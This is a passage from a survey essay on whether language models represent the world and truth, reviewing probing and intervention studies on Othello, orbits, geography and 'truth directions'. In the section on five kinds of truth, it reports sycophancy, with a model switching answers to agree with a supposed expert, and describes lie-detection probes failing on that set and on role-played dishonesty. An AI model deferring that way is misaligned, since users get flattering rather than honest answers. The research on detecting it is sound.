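Most of the gain came from training on ordinary text, which is surprising because little of that text can have described draining beakers. But for the beakers, the probe scored only about eleven points higher than it did with random weights. It recovered a complete situation 14.3% of the time for the beakers and 53.8% of the time for the rooms. The information was also not neatly separated by object. In the rooms, the probe could read an object's state from the words for a different object almost as accurately as from the words for the object itself (93.2% against 94.6% for T5).

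To test whether T5 used the information the probe had found, Li, Nye and Andreas took two texts with the same beakers. One ended by emptying the first beaker and the other by emptying the second. They copied the activations for the second beaker from the second text into the first text. The resulting internal state represented both beakers as empty, which matched neither text. T5's next instruction was consistent with two empty beakers 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the original states. So T5 did use the information, though imperfectly.

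A sceptic who concedes entailment can accept this result too. The probe classified claims as true, false or open given the text so far, and a claim is true in this sense when the text and the rules of the game entail it. Tracking a described situation is therefore nearly the same here as tracking what its description entails. The experiment is evidence against the view that models follow only surface patterns, but Grindrod formulated a different claim.

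### A board that the network never saw

In the board game Othello, one player has black discs and the other white. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A written record of a game lists only the squares where the players put discs, so a reader has to work out each disc's present colour from the sequence of moves.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT network on the move sequences of 20 million random Othello games. Each of its 60 tokens stood for a square where players can move, and the network was given no information about which squares were neighbours. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Removing every training game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves raised this rate to just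 0.02%, so the network was not relying on memorised games.

Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" were wrong about at least a fifth of the squares, while nonlinear probes were wrong about as few as 1.7%. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the resulting worry that the probe, not the network, was working out the board. When the network had random weights, nonlinear probes were wrong about roughly a quarter of the squares. This answers the worry only in part, because a trained network might do part of the computation and the probe the rest.

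The interventions were more convincing. Li, Hopkins and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. On 1,000 positions that could occur in play, the network wrongly included or omitted an average of 0.12 moves, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. On 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. The network could not have been matching these unreachable positions to games it had seen.

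*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) then found that the network encoded the board linearly, according to whether each disc belonged to the player about to move. The labels "mine" and "yours" therefore swapped with every turn. A linear probe for these categories reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for black and white. Earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict a disc's colour. Adding a single vector to the activations at each layer flipped a disc in the network's representation, with an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the intervention.

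The network's representation of the board only partly explains how it plays. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the complete board. When few squares are empty, most of them are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough to find them. Editing the board representation still changed the moves late in the game, so the network probably combines several methods. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the work with seven language models, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in what they call unsupervised grounding, and found that the models had learned similar features of the board.

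Othello also shows that structure can leave open what tokens refer to. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) counts the assignment of tokens to squares as a convention. Suppose we turn the board through 180 degrees, to the other player's view, and reinterpret every token accordingly, so that "C5" stands for the square usually called F4. The opening position looks the same and discs still flip along straight lines, so every recorded game remains legal. Reflecting the board in either long diagonal works too. The network could not learn from the records which of these layouts the players used, and a probe recovers the usual layout because its training labels use it.

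This is the permutation argument on a much smaller scale. There are more than 10⁸¹ ways to assign 60 tokens to 60 squares. The game records rule out nearly all of these assignments, which would scramble the lines along which discs flip and make the recorded games illegal. The records don't determine which way round the board is.

### Orbits without gravity

Othello might be a favourable case, because it is hard to predict legal moves without knowing the board. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied a case where good predictions did not require the theory a physicist would use. They trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems, each given as a list of positions. On new systems its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect.)

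They then trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. They used software to search for a formula that fit the network's answers in each of five samples of solar systems. It found five different formulas, all wrong. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time from a comparison system that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

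Vafa and colleagues object to ordinary probes because a probe may be able to predict many different descriptions of a situation from a network's activations, but cannot show which of them the network uses. They instead train the network on small, artificial new tasks that depend only on the situation, and observe how it generalises. On Othello, a transformer that had learned to predict moves was no better than an untrained one at treating two records of the same board alike (0.703 against 0.708, where 1 is perfect), and worse at telling different boards apart (0.624 against 0.843). When Vafa and colleagues trained models to output the board itself, the models' incorrect boards often had exactly the same legal moves as the correct ones, so the models had recovered "enough of" the board for their original task.

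The newer results are compatible with the probes' 99% accuracy because the experiments measure different things. Nanda and colleagues showed that the activations encode the state of the board and that the network uses this information to choose moves. The newer experiments suggest that a network with this information will not necessarily use it when learning something else from a few examples. The first finding is more relevant to whether the network tracks the board, but the second limits what we can infer about whether it would use that information for new tasks.

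The failure with gravity also depended on details of the design. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that the original study cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own random vector. The network started with no indication that interval 3,000 was next to interval 3,001, and it never fully learned which intervals were adjacent. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues instead gave their networks the coordinates as plain numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not accumulate.

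What the networks then learned depended on how much of the past they received. With the last 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only the last two positions, the force came out at about 0.999 and the ellipse at about 0.9. The reason is visible in the standard approximation for a moving body:

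r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt².

Here r(t) is the position at time t and Δt is the time between observations. A network given two positions has everything on the right-hand side except the acceleration a(t), which is the force divided by the mass, so it has to compute the acceleration or something equivalent. A network given a hundred positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and extend it, and Liu and colleagues found that this gave better predictions than using two positions. Training for prediction favours the description that predicts best from the available data, which may not be the deepest one.

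Whether a model has learned Newton's law matters less for the sceptic's claim than for automated physics. An ellipse correctly describes a planet's path. Astronomers could say truly that Mars was in Leo, and know what would make this false, long before anyone had a theory of gravity. A model that lacks Newton's law may still track the positions that make such sentences true.

### How much freedom a match allows

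Newman objected that a structural match is easy to find if we may define the relations freely, and a milder form of this objection applies to linear probes. With 4,096 weights for each coordinate, a probe could fit the positions of up to about 4,096 cities even if they were scattered at random over a map. A match is therefore stronger evidence when the fit uses few adjustable numbers, when the match holds for items not used in the fitting, and when nobody had to supply the pairings.

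Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, varied this freedom in a study of colour words. They used an existing survey in which 51 people had named each of 330 colour samples. They placed the samples in CIELAB, a space where distances correspond to how different two colours look, and compared their arrangement with the vectors for colour words in BERT and two similar models.

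In the stricter comparison, they ranked all pairs of 18 common colour words by how similar the words were in the model, ranked the same pairs by how similar the colours were, and measured how well the two rankings agreed, without fitting a map between them. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement, BERT scored 0.26 with words taken from natural sentences. Shuffling the colours removed the correlation. In the looser comparison, they fitted a linear map from word vectors to colours and subtracted from its score the score of the same procedure on shuffled colours. The best model scored 0.78 after this subtraction.

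The agreement is real, but much of it can be obtained without a large network. Simple counts of which words occur near each colour word scored 0.70 to 0.72 on the looser test. Older word vectors, which ignore context, scored 0.72 on that test and 0.23 on the stricter one. Text evidently contains a good deal of information about which colours look alike, perhaps because people use "violet" and "purple" for the same flowers.

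None of this gives a model access to the colour red, but it suggests that little may be missing. In Othello, for instance, if the relations between the 60 words for moves are already right, learning which square "C5" stands for is enough to fix what all the others stand for. The same relations would also fit the board turned halfway round or reflected across either diagonal, but each of these changes puts "C5" on a different square.

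Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested this idea on language models in 2022. They gave a model a few text grids in which the word "left" described the position of a marked cell, then tested it on related words, such as "right", with similar grids. They did the same with colours. The smaller models, such as GPT-2, did poorly. The largest, a version of GPT-3, learned the words in the examples and also applied several words that were not in them.

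The grids and colour codes were still text, and GPT-3 may have been trained on similar ones, so strictly speaking the examples connected words to other symbols. But if the structure were wrong, examples of "left" would not have helped with "right", even in a grid made of text. The sceptic can still object that the model lacked the connection until somebody supplied it. That is a much smaller deficit than having access only to words, and children also depend on other people to tell them which colour is called "red".

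Pictures could supply many such connections at once. In 2024, Søgaard and colleagues compared four families of language models with three kinds of vision model, and found that the language models partly converge on the same structure as the vision models. The match was worse for words with several meanings and depended on how common a word was. That year, Minyoung Huh and colleagues also proposed the "platonic representation hypothesis", that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They gave captions to language models and the corresponding pictures to vision models, and checked whether each caption's nearest neighbors in the language model matched its picture's nearest neighbors in the vision model. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the best score was about 0.16 out of 1. They left open whether this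 was strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with a lot left to explain.

The low score is a problem for inferring what words refer to from structure alone, because many wrong pairings of words and pictures might score nearly as well. A better test would withhold all the pairings, have a program find the best match from structure alone, and count how many words it assigned to the right pictures. Even a perfect result would not distinguish the two communities that use "cat" for different animals.

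### A map of the world or of the texts

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave the names of 39,585 places to Meta's Llama-2 models and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations at the end of its name. On places outside the probe's training set, R² was 0.91 for the largest model. It was 0.84 for the death years of 37,539 historical figures, but only 0.36 for locations within New York City.

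Gurnee and Tegmark noted that a model might store only which country each place is in. The probe could then learn where the countries are from its own training labels and put every French town in the middle of France, so the map would be in the probe, not in the model. To test this, they left out one country at a time while training the probe. They measured error as the share of places that the probe put closer to a town's true location than it put the town itself, which would be 0.5 by chance. The error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 for places in the omitted countries. The probe tended to put these countries in the right direction but not in the right spot, and they called this weak evidence that the model had learned the geometry.

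They also found single neurons that responded to time or place. When they fixed one "time neuron" at different values, Llama-2's guess about the decade in which a song, film or book appeared changed with it. This is some evidence that the model uses what the neuron represents, but it is much weaker than the evidence from thousands of edited boards in Othello, because it covers only one neuron and one kind of question.

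Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested whether the results need a language model. He averaged fixed word vectors over the words in each name and trained the same probes on the same places and people. R² was between 0.50 and 0.59 for location and between 0.42 and 0.57 for year of death. Llama-2 did considerably better, but much of its advantage came from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Within a country or a century, every method ordered the items poorly. Fixed vectors for Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places that share a name, matched the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia on location and the smallest Llama-2 on year of death.

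This seriously weakens the inference that a model has a map because a probe succeeds. A map that has France and Japan in the right places but jumbles the towns inside them is hard to tell from a list of countries. We don't know whether the best current models would do better within countries, but the improvement with model size that Gurnee and Tegmark found gives some reason to expect it.

The names "Lyon" and "Grenoble" occur with similar words largely because the cities are near each other, though, so the word vectors carry information about the cities' locations as well as about words. That meets the first of the two conditions for tracking. Barenholtz's comparison cannot show whether anything uses this information as information about location, and he does not consider the causal experiments.

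One way to test whether a model has a map and uses it would be to replace Lyon's location in the model's internal state with Osaka's and ask a range of questions. If the model used a map, the distance to Paris, the local time and the nearest sea should all change together, while the city's population and its famous restaurants should stay the same. If only the answer about the country changed, a list of countries would be the better explanation. The form of the probe also matters. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) points out that longitude runs in a loop, so two neighbouring islands in Fiji can have longitudes of nearly +180 and −180 degrees. A linear probe for longitude would be trained to put them at opposite edges of the map, even if the model represented them side by side. Predicting a point on a globe in three dimensions would avoid this.

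A probe could recover the locations of cities from a model that represents only what people have written about them. Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh showed in 2012 that the words of *The Lord of the Rings* encode the layout of Middle-earth, so a text can yield a map of a place that doesn't exist. Texts about real places mostly match where those places are, so a probe that succeeds on ordinary cities can't show whether the model represents their actual locations or only what the texts say.

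When writers share a mistake, a model's representation of the world can be distinguished from its representation of what people say. The experiment with invented households, whose letters give the wrong number of cats, therefore has a counterpart using maps. Many European maps of the seventeenth century drew California as an island, although Francisco de Ulloa had sailed to the head of the Gulf of California in 1539 and found land. Suppose a model trained on writing from that period had an internal map that showed land at the head of the gulf. If it used this map to predict travellers' routes, while still predicting that most writers would write "island", it would represent the coast separately from what people said about it.

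## Internal signals of whether a sentence is true

A model could have an accurate map of France and still have no internal state that reflects whether the sentence "Lyon is in France" is true. Since 2022, researchers have been looking inside language models for a signal that separates true sentences from false ones on any topic. They have found a signal that does this for many simple statements, but it is much less clear whether it tracks truth itself or something that usually accompanies truth, such as what most texts say.

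### A direction for truth

The usual experiment starts with a list of statements, half of them true. The researcher runs the model on each statement and records the activations at the end, where the model has processed every word. The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract one average from another:

v = average activations for true statements − average activations for false statements.

The numbers in v then serve as the weights of a linear probe, which gives each new statement a score. If true statements score higher than false ones on every subject, truth can be read along a single direction. This is not guaranteed, because "Paris is in France" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-four" have little in common apart from being true.

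Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for such a direction without labelling any statement as true. They turned each yes-or-no question into a pair of statements, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no", and trained a probe to give each a probability p of being true. The training minimised

(p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1)² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

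The left-hand term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. The right-hand term is small when one of them is close to zero, which stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Averaged over five models, the probe was correct on 71.2% of questions and the models' own answers on 67.2%. When the prompt contained questions with wrong answers, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy did not fall.

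In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on labelled statements about several topics and tested them on a new topic. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann tested this method and one that needs no labels on Meta's LLaMA-30b. The labelled method classified 81% to 83% of scientific statements correctly, but only 37% to 41% of negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. The unlabelled method did little better than chance on simple sentences and their negations, mostly because the probe had learned to recognise negation.

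Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that logical consistency cannot be enough to identify truth. The formula above rewards any property that exactly one statement in each pair has. Being true is one such property, but for a clear-cut question, so is being what most people believe. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly points out that the method first removes the obvious difference between the "yes" and "no" wordings, then finds the next most prominent difference, which need not be knowledge.

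Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found stronger evidence using simpler statements and Meta's Llama-2 models. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers correctly classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish words. Marks and Tegmark also asked the 13-billion-parameter model whether false statements about Spanish words were true, while adding to its activations a direction learned from statements about cities. This moved the model's answers 85% of the way to those it gave for true statements.

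### Sentences with "not"

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), explained why negation had caused so much trouble. They found that truth occupies two directions, not one. Roughly,

activations ≈ average + t·G + t·n·P.

Here t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and n is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. G is a general truth direction, and P is a direction that reverses with negation. Truth therefore moves the activations along G + P in affirmative statements and along G − P in negated ones. If P is longer than G, these point in partly opposite directions, and a probe trained only on affirmative statements will tend to label true negated statements false and false ones true. A classifier that used both directions labeled 94% of simple statements correctly.

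Many of the later studies report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. It is 1 for a perfect probe, 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a probe that scores every false statement above every true one. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured it for a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction learned from affirmative statements scored 0.98 on other affirmative statements but 0.08 on negated ones, where the general direction scored 0.95.

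The failures on negation show that a probe can do very well on the kind of statement it was trained on while detecting something other than truth, but they do not show that models lack a general truth signal.

### How text alone can produce the signal

Nobody labels sentences as true or false during pretraining, so it is not obvious why a model would learn the distinction. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the distinction helps a model predict text, because true statements tend to occur together, and so do false ones.

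Suppose that every text names two capital cities. With probability ρ the writer is reliable and both are right. Otherwise the writer picks both at random from a long list. A network that ignores the writer's reliability can do no better than give the correct second capital a probability of about ρ every time. But a network that has memorised the capitals can check the first one. If the text begins "The capital of France is Paris", the writer is almost certainly reliable, and the network can be confident that Japan's capital will be Tokyo. If it begins "The capital of France is Rome", almost any city could come next. For a long list of cities, the average saving on the second capital is

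H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ) bits.

This is one bit when half the writers are reliable, but only 0.08 bits when 99% of them are.

Even when 99% of its training texts were true, a one-layer network learned to separate true texts from false ones. It memorised the facts after about 1,000 batches of training, but the truth signal appeared only after about 7,500. Ravfogel and colleagues worked out the mechanism in a simplified version of the network. "France" leads the network to predict "Paris". When "Paris" follows, its contribution partly cancels that prediction, leaving a short vector. When "Rome" follows, less is cancelled and the vector is longer. The network then rescales every vector to the same length, a standard step in language models, which turns the difference in length into a difference in direction. The rescaling also makes the network assign a higher probability to "Tokyo"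 as the answer for "Japan" after a true statement than after a false one.

It is harder to establish whether real falsehoods occur together. Ravfogel and colleagues used news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. About 2.1% of the events were "certain-false", and two events from the same article were both certain-false twice as often as chance would predict. But this label means that the article presents the event as not having happened, as in "The army did not attack", and such a sentence can be true. The result therefore shows only that denials cluster.

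Their test on Llama-3-8B is more convincing. The model gave the correct answer about four and a half times as much probability after two true statements as after two false ones. Pushing the activations towards "true" tended to raise that probability, even after false statements. The signal evidently affects how much the model relies on what it has memorised.

In the toy model, however, "true" means the answer that the training texts usually give. If most writers thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia, the network would learn to treat "Sydney" as true and "Canberra" as false. The toy model therefore explains how a truth signal could develop from agreement among texts alone. The signal in a real model may still be connected to the world, since texts agree about Paris partly because people have been there.

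### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues collected five kinds of statement for *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (February 2026), the most detailed study of how general the signal is.

| Kind of truth | A true example | A false example |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes |
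| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is not wrong | Telling a jury the correct information is wrong |

Linear probes trained on activations from Llama-3.3-70B, a chat model from Meta, distinguished true sentences from false ones with an AUROC above 0.95 within each of five kinds of sentence. A probe trained on any one kind also did well on the other four, so the signal it detected was not specific to the subject matter of its training sentences.

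The probes failed on two sets of lies, one of which tested sycophancy. The researchers asked the model multiple-choice science questions, then asked again after a supposed expert had stated an answer. In 8.5% of cases the model switched from its original answer to the expert's. The researchers paired these cases with ones where the expert favoured the model's original answer. The model agreed with the expert in both, so a probe could not tell them apart by detecting agreement. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of about 0.55, close to guessing.

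In the other set, the user asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Because the user had asked for false statements, the researchers counted true ones as lies. A probe should therefore score close to 0 if it tracked literal truth and close to 1 if it tracked whether the model was doing what the user expected. The probe again scored about 0.55, which fits neither possibility. The request to pretend had changed the activations so much that the usual direction barely separated true statements from false ones.

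When the researchers trained one probe on all the sets together, it did well on every set. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on one kind of statement had failed to find it. But this probe cannot be detecting literal truth, because its training labels count a true statement as honest in the ordinary sets and as a lie in the pretending set. It may have found something like honesty in context, or it may have added together several separate signals, since a space of 8,192 dimensions has plenty of room for them. Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions could be combinations of more specific ones. When a reader of *Truth is Universal* asked Bürger about this possibility, he said he could not rule it out for the general direction in that study.

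Their steering experiments support the same conclusion. These used a smaller model, Llama-8B, and 1,024 factual questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as two people's names. They added directions to the activations and measured how the odds of the correct answer changed. Directions specific to one kind of statement improved the odds by about 5% on average, while the general direction made them about 7% worse. These effects are small, but they suggest that the model makes little use of the general direction in answering factual questions, even though a probe can read truth from it. The specific directions therefore come closer to meeting Millière and Buckner's conditions for tracking.

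Training a model as a chatbot seems to have made the signal less uniform. In a separate comparison, probes trained on ordinary truths had an AUROC of 0.74 on the sycophancy set in the base version of Llama-70B, but 0.62 in the chat version. A probe trained on the sycophancy set could still detect which answer the chat model had originally preferred, but this information lay further from the direction that separates ordinary truths from falsehoods than it did in the base model.

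### Truths that a model has to work out

The questions in the sycophancy set also differ from the ordinary statements in that many science questions require calculation or reasoning, not just recall. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that this difference matters a great deal. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and varied how much a model has to do to judge a statement.

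For recalled facts, such as "The city of Paris is in France", probes were almost perfectly accurate from the fourth layer onwards. But between the fourth and tenth layers, the same probes classified true negated statements as false and false ones as true. In the middle layers they classified both kinds of statement correctly, so the general truth direction seems to emerge as the model processes the sentence. Probes trained on statements about single cities also worked on negated statements and on statements about pairs of cities joined by "and".

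They did much worse on statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on such lists reached only 0.82, and a probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five. Performance began to drop with lists of three. Lists of two are easier because the model can judge them without counting, by checking whether both cities are in the country.

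Probes showed a similar decline on arithmetic. They could distinguish equations like "37 + 15 = 52" from ones with a wrong sum, though only in later layers. True and false equations were much harder to separate with two operations, as in "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", and harder still with three. A probe trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three.

Poulis and colleagues did not test whether the models could judge these statements when asked. A small model may be unable to work out (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) in one pass over the sentence, in which case it would have no internal signal of the sentence's truth for a probe to detect. The four models in the study had between two and nine billion parameters, and the signal could well extend to harder statements in larger models. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if the signal came mainly from comparing a statement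 with a memorised answer, as in the toy model.

The wording of the prompt also affects these signals. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement, the direction that separated true from false was almost perpendicular to the direction found without the question. Probes trained on arithmetic also judged recalled facts better with such instructions. The question may make the model evaluate the statement in a way it otherwise would not.

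### Truth, plausibility or what texts say

The easiest rival explanation to test is that the signal tracks how probable the text is. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama-2 gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, though it makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark found that true negated statements about cities generally had lower probability than false ones. Where false statements were more probable than true ones, probes trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at identifying which were true, but good truth probes still worked. So the signal does not just measure probability.

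Interventions separated truth from likelihood less clearly. Adding a direction learned from likely and unlikely text moved Llama-2-13B's verdicts on false statements 70% of the way towards "true", and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why. Evidently, a direction can change a model's verdict on whether a statement is true even if it does not reliably distinguish true statements from false ones.

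The signal might also be the model's own answer. If this means the word the model is about to produce, there is good evidence against it. Burns and colleagues' probe stayed accurate when the model's answers got worse, and Marks and Tegmark recorded activations while the model was reading statements, before anyone asked whether they were true. If it means the model's estimate of what is true, the signal could still track truth, because a state can track truth and sometimes be mistaken. The signal does seem to depend on what the model knows. Vicidomini's direction scored 0.94 on common facts but 0.79 on a set of facts of which the model could correctly complete only 32%.

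Levinstein and Herrmann warn against calling a probe's output the model's opinion. If your uncle is always wrong about the stock market, you can make excellent forecasts by reversing his advice, but the forecasts are yours, not his. Likewise, a probe could use a model's activations to accurately classify sentences as true or false, even if the model uses those activations differently.

The hardest alternative to rule out is that the signal follows what people commonly write or believe. Researchers can only train probes on statements whose truth they are sure of, and these are mostly statements that everybody accepts. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their data cannot separate truth from common belief. Even if a probe correctly classified popular misconceptions that specialists have refuted, the signal might still follow what specialists write.

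Statements that nobody has written before are a better test, because a model cannot classify them by whether texts agree. The lists of five cities are a good example, and an AUROC of 0.82 is fair evidence that the signal is more than a memory of texts. A model could still classify a list by combining facts found in texts, such as that Munich is in Germany, but people judge such lists in the same way. Long arithmetic would be even better evidence, since the right answer does not depend on anyone's opinion, but the signal was weakest there.

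### Frodo and the Ring

Ying and colleagues classify "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as a fictional truth. Probes trained on empirical truths transfer to statements like this, although the events described never happened.

A sceptic could conclude that the signal tracks what texts say. *The Lord of the Rings* and writing about it agree about Frodo, just as atlases agree about Lyon. If the signal tracked the actual world, it should differ greatly between a claim about Frodo and a claim about Lyon.

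But the sentence may be short for "In *The Lord of the Rings*, Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", which is true. People usually mean something like this when they talk about characters in novels, and it would count as a correct answer in a quiz. The experiment encouraged this interpretation by presenting each statement as the reply to "Please tell me a fact." If so, the probe is right about Frodo for the same reason that it is right about Lyon, except that the Frodo sentence is made true by a book rather than a place.

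The transfer does not show which of these interpretations is right, because what is true in a story and what texts say about the story are nearly the same. Testing the sentence with two openings, "In Tolkien's novel" and "In the history of Europe", would help. A signal of truth should be high with the first opening and low with the second. It should also be high for "No historical person carried the One Ring to Mordor", which is true although few texts say so. A signal that reflected only how familiar the claim is would not follow this pattern.

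Some researchers avoid the problem by giving fiction a category of its own. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) proposed a probe with more than two categories in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) used it in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* to treat fictional statements as neither true nor false. Dies and colleagues also gave 21 models a hundred statements from fiction, or a hundred with invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", and then asked about ordinary facts. The statements with invented names generally disrupted the models' correct verdicts more than the fictional ones did, and often made a model withdraw more than half of them. Familiarity therefore affects how stable a model's verdicts are, which gives the sceptic's interpretation some support, but this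 result does not show whether the probes detect familiarity in the case of Frodo.

### From truth values to truth conditions

Even a perfect signal of truth would indicate only whether a sentence is true. It would be the same for "Lyon is in France" and "99 < 100", although different things make them true. A model with only this signal would be like someone who learns from a reliable friend that a Hungarian sentence is true but has no idea what would have made it false.

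The signal also would not determine whether "cat" refers to cats or dogs. If the two communities that write identical texts about John's pets both describe the pets correctly, every sentence has the same truth value in both communities. Two identical models, one in each community, could therefore have the same truth signal, and it would be accurate in both.

A study of truth conditions has to keep the sentence the same and change the situation.

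| Sentence | John has no cats | He has one | He has two | He has three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John has at least one cat | false | true | true | true |
| John has at least two cats | false | false | true | true |
| John has exactly three cats | false | false | false | true |
| John has no cats | true | false | false | false |

Most experiments on truth probes test sentences only against the actual world. A probe could classify all of those sentences correctly and still be wrong about other situations. If a model's internal state reflects truth conditions, the probe's output for a sentence should change whenever a change in the described situation makes the sentence true or false. For example, the output for "There are at least two cats" should change between one cat and two, while the output for "There are no cats" should change between none and one. The test should describe the situations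 in varied wording and include combinations of sentence and situation that were not in the probe's training data.

There is some evidence that the signal responds to the situation and is not fixed for each sentence. Poulis and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Stefan Schouten and colleagues, who found that adding a premise before a statement can change whether a probe classifies the statement as true. But as in the beaker experiment, this may show only that the model tracks what a description entails, which the sceptic concedes.

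Suppositions could also help separate truth in the actual world from truth in an imagined one. After "Suppose that Lyon had become part of Italy in 1860", the sentence "Lyon is in France" is still true of the actual world but false in the imagined one. A model that grasps truth conditions needs to represent both truth values, so a single truth direction would not be enough. Researchers could look for two separate internal states and alter only the one for the imagined world. If the model then changed its answers about which country Lyon would have been in, but still answered correctly that Lyon is in France today, it would be using a separate truth value for each world.

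## Tests that set a sentence against a situation

The truth-value judgement task is a standard way for linguists to test the same sentence against different situations. A person learns about a situation, hears a sentence and says whether it is true. With young children, the experimenter often acts out a story with toys, and the child says whether a puppet described it correctly. The task suits both children and language models because they don't have to explain their answers. A model can learn about the situation from a description, a picture or the result of an action it takes.

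### Situations in words

In classical logic, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get €50" is false only if Paul mows the lawn and doesn't get the money. In *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) compared 25 models with 313 people on such sentences in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. Each of the 54 items per language described a situation, quoted somebody's "if" sentence and asked whether the second half of that sentence was true.

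In the control items, the first half of the "if" sentence was true, and the context also settled whether the second half was true. Models did as well as people on these items, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model could answer from the context and ignore the "if" sentence.

In the critical items, the if-clause was false. If Paul didn't mow the lawn, he could logically still have earned €50 some other way, but most people assume that he didn't, and the researchers scored "no" as correct. For "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven", they scored "yes" as correct even when John wasn't hungry, because the pizza doesn't depend on his appetite. People gave the expected answer more than 88% of the time for sentences like the one about Paul and 57% of the time for sentences like the one about pizza. Llama 3.3 gave it 97% and 17% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 11% and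 3%.

The critical items measure whether a model can guess what a speaker means beyond the literal words, so Gemini's scores don't show that it gets truth conditions wrong. According to Morosi and colleagues, Gemini was one of twelve models that kept closely to the logic of "if", while eight others treated every "if" as "if and only if".

The form of a verb can also affect what follows from a sentence. "Lena ran downstairs" entails that she got there, but "Lena was running downstairs" does not. In *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 16 short stories in both forms and asked whether it was true, for example, that Lena was downstairs. They repeated each question with 30 variations of the prompt.

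| Story | Statement | Answer scored as correct | Models correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena ran downstairs | Lena downstairs | true | 88% | 88% |
| Lena ran downstairs | Lena not downstairs | false | 89% | 93% |
| Lena was running downstairs | Lena downstairs | false | 35% | 61% |
| Lena was running downstairs | Lena not downstairs | true | 18% | 71% |

The best measure of sensitivity to the situation is how much judgments of a statement change when the story changes. When "ran" in the story was changed to "was running", the share of people who accepted "Lena not downstairs" rose from at most 7% to 71%. The models hardly responded to the change, with their acceptance rising from at most 11% to 18%.

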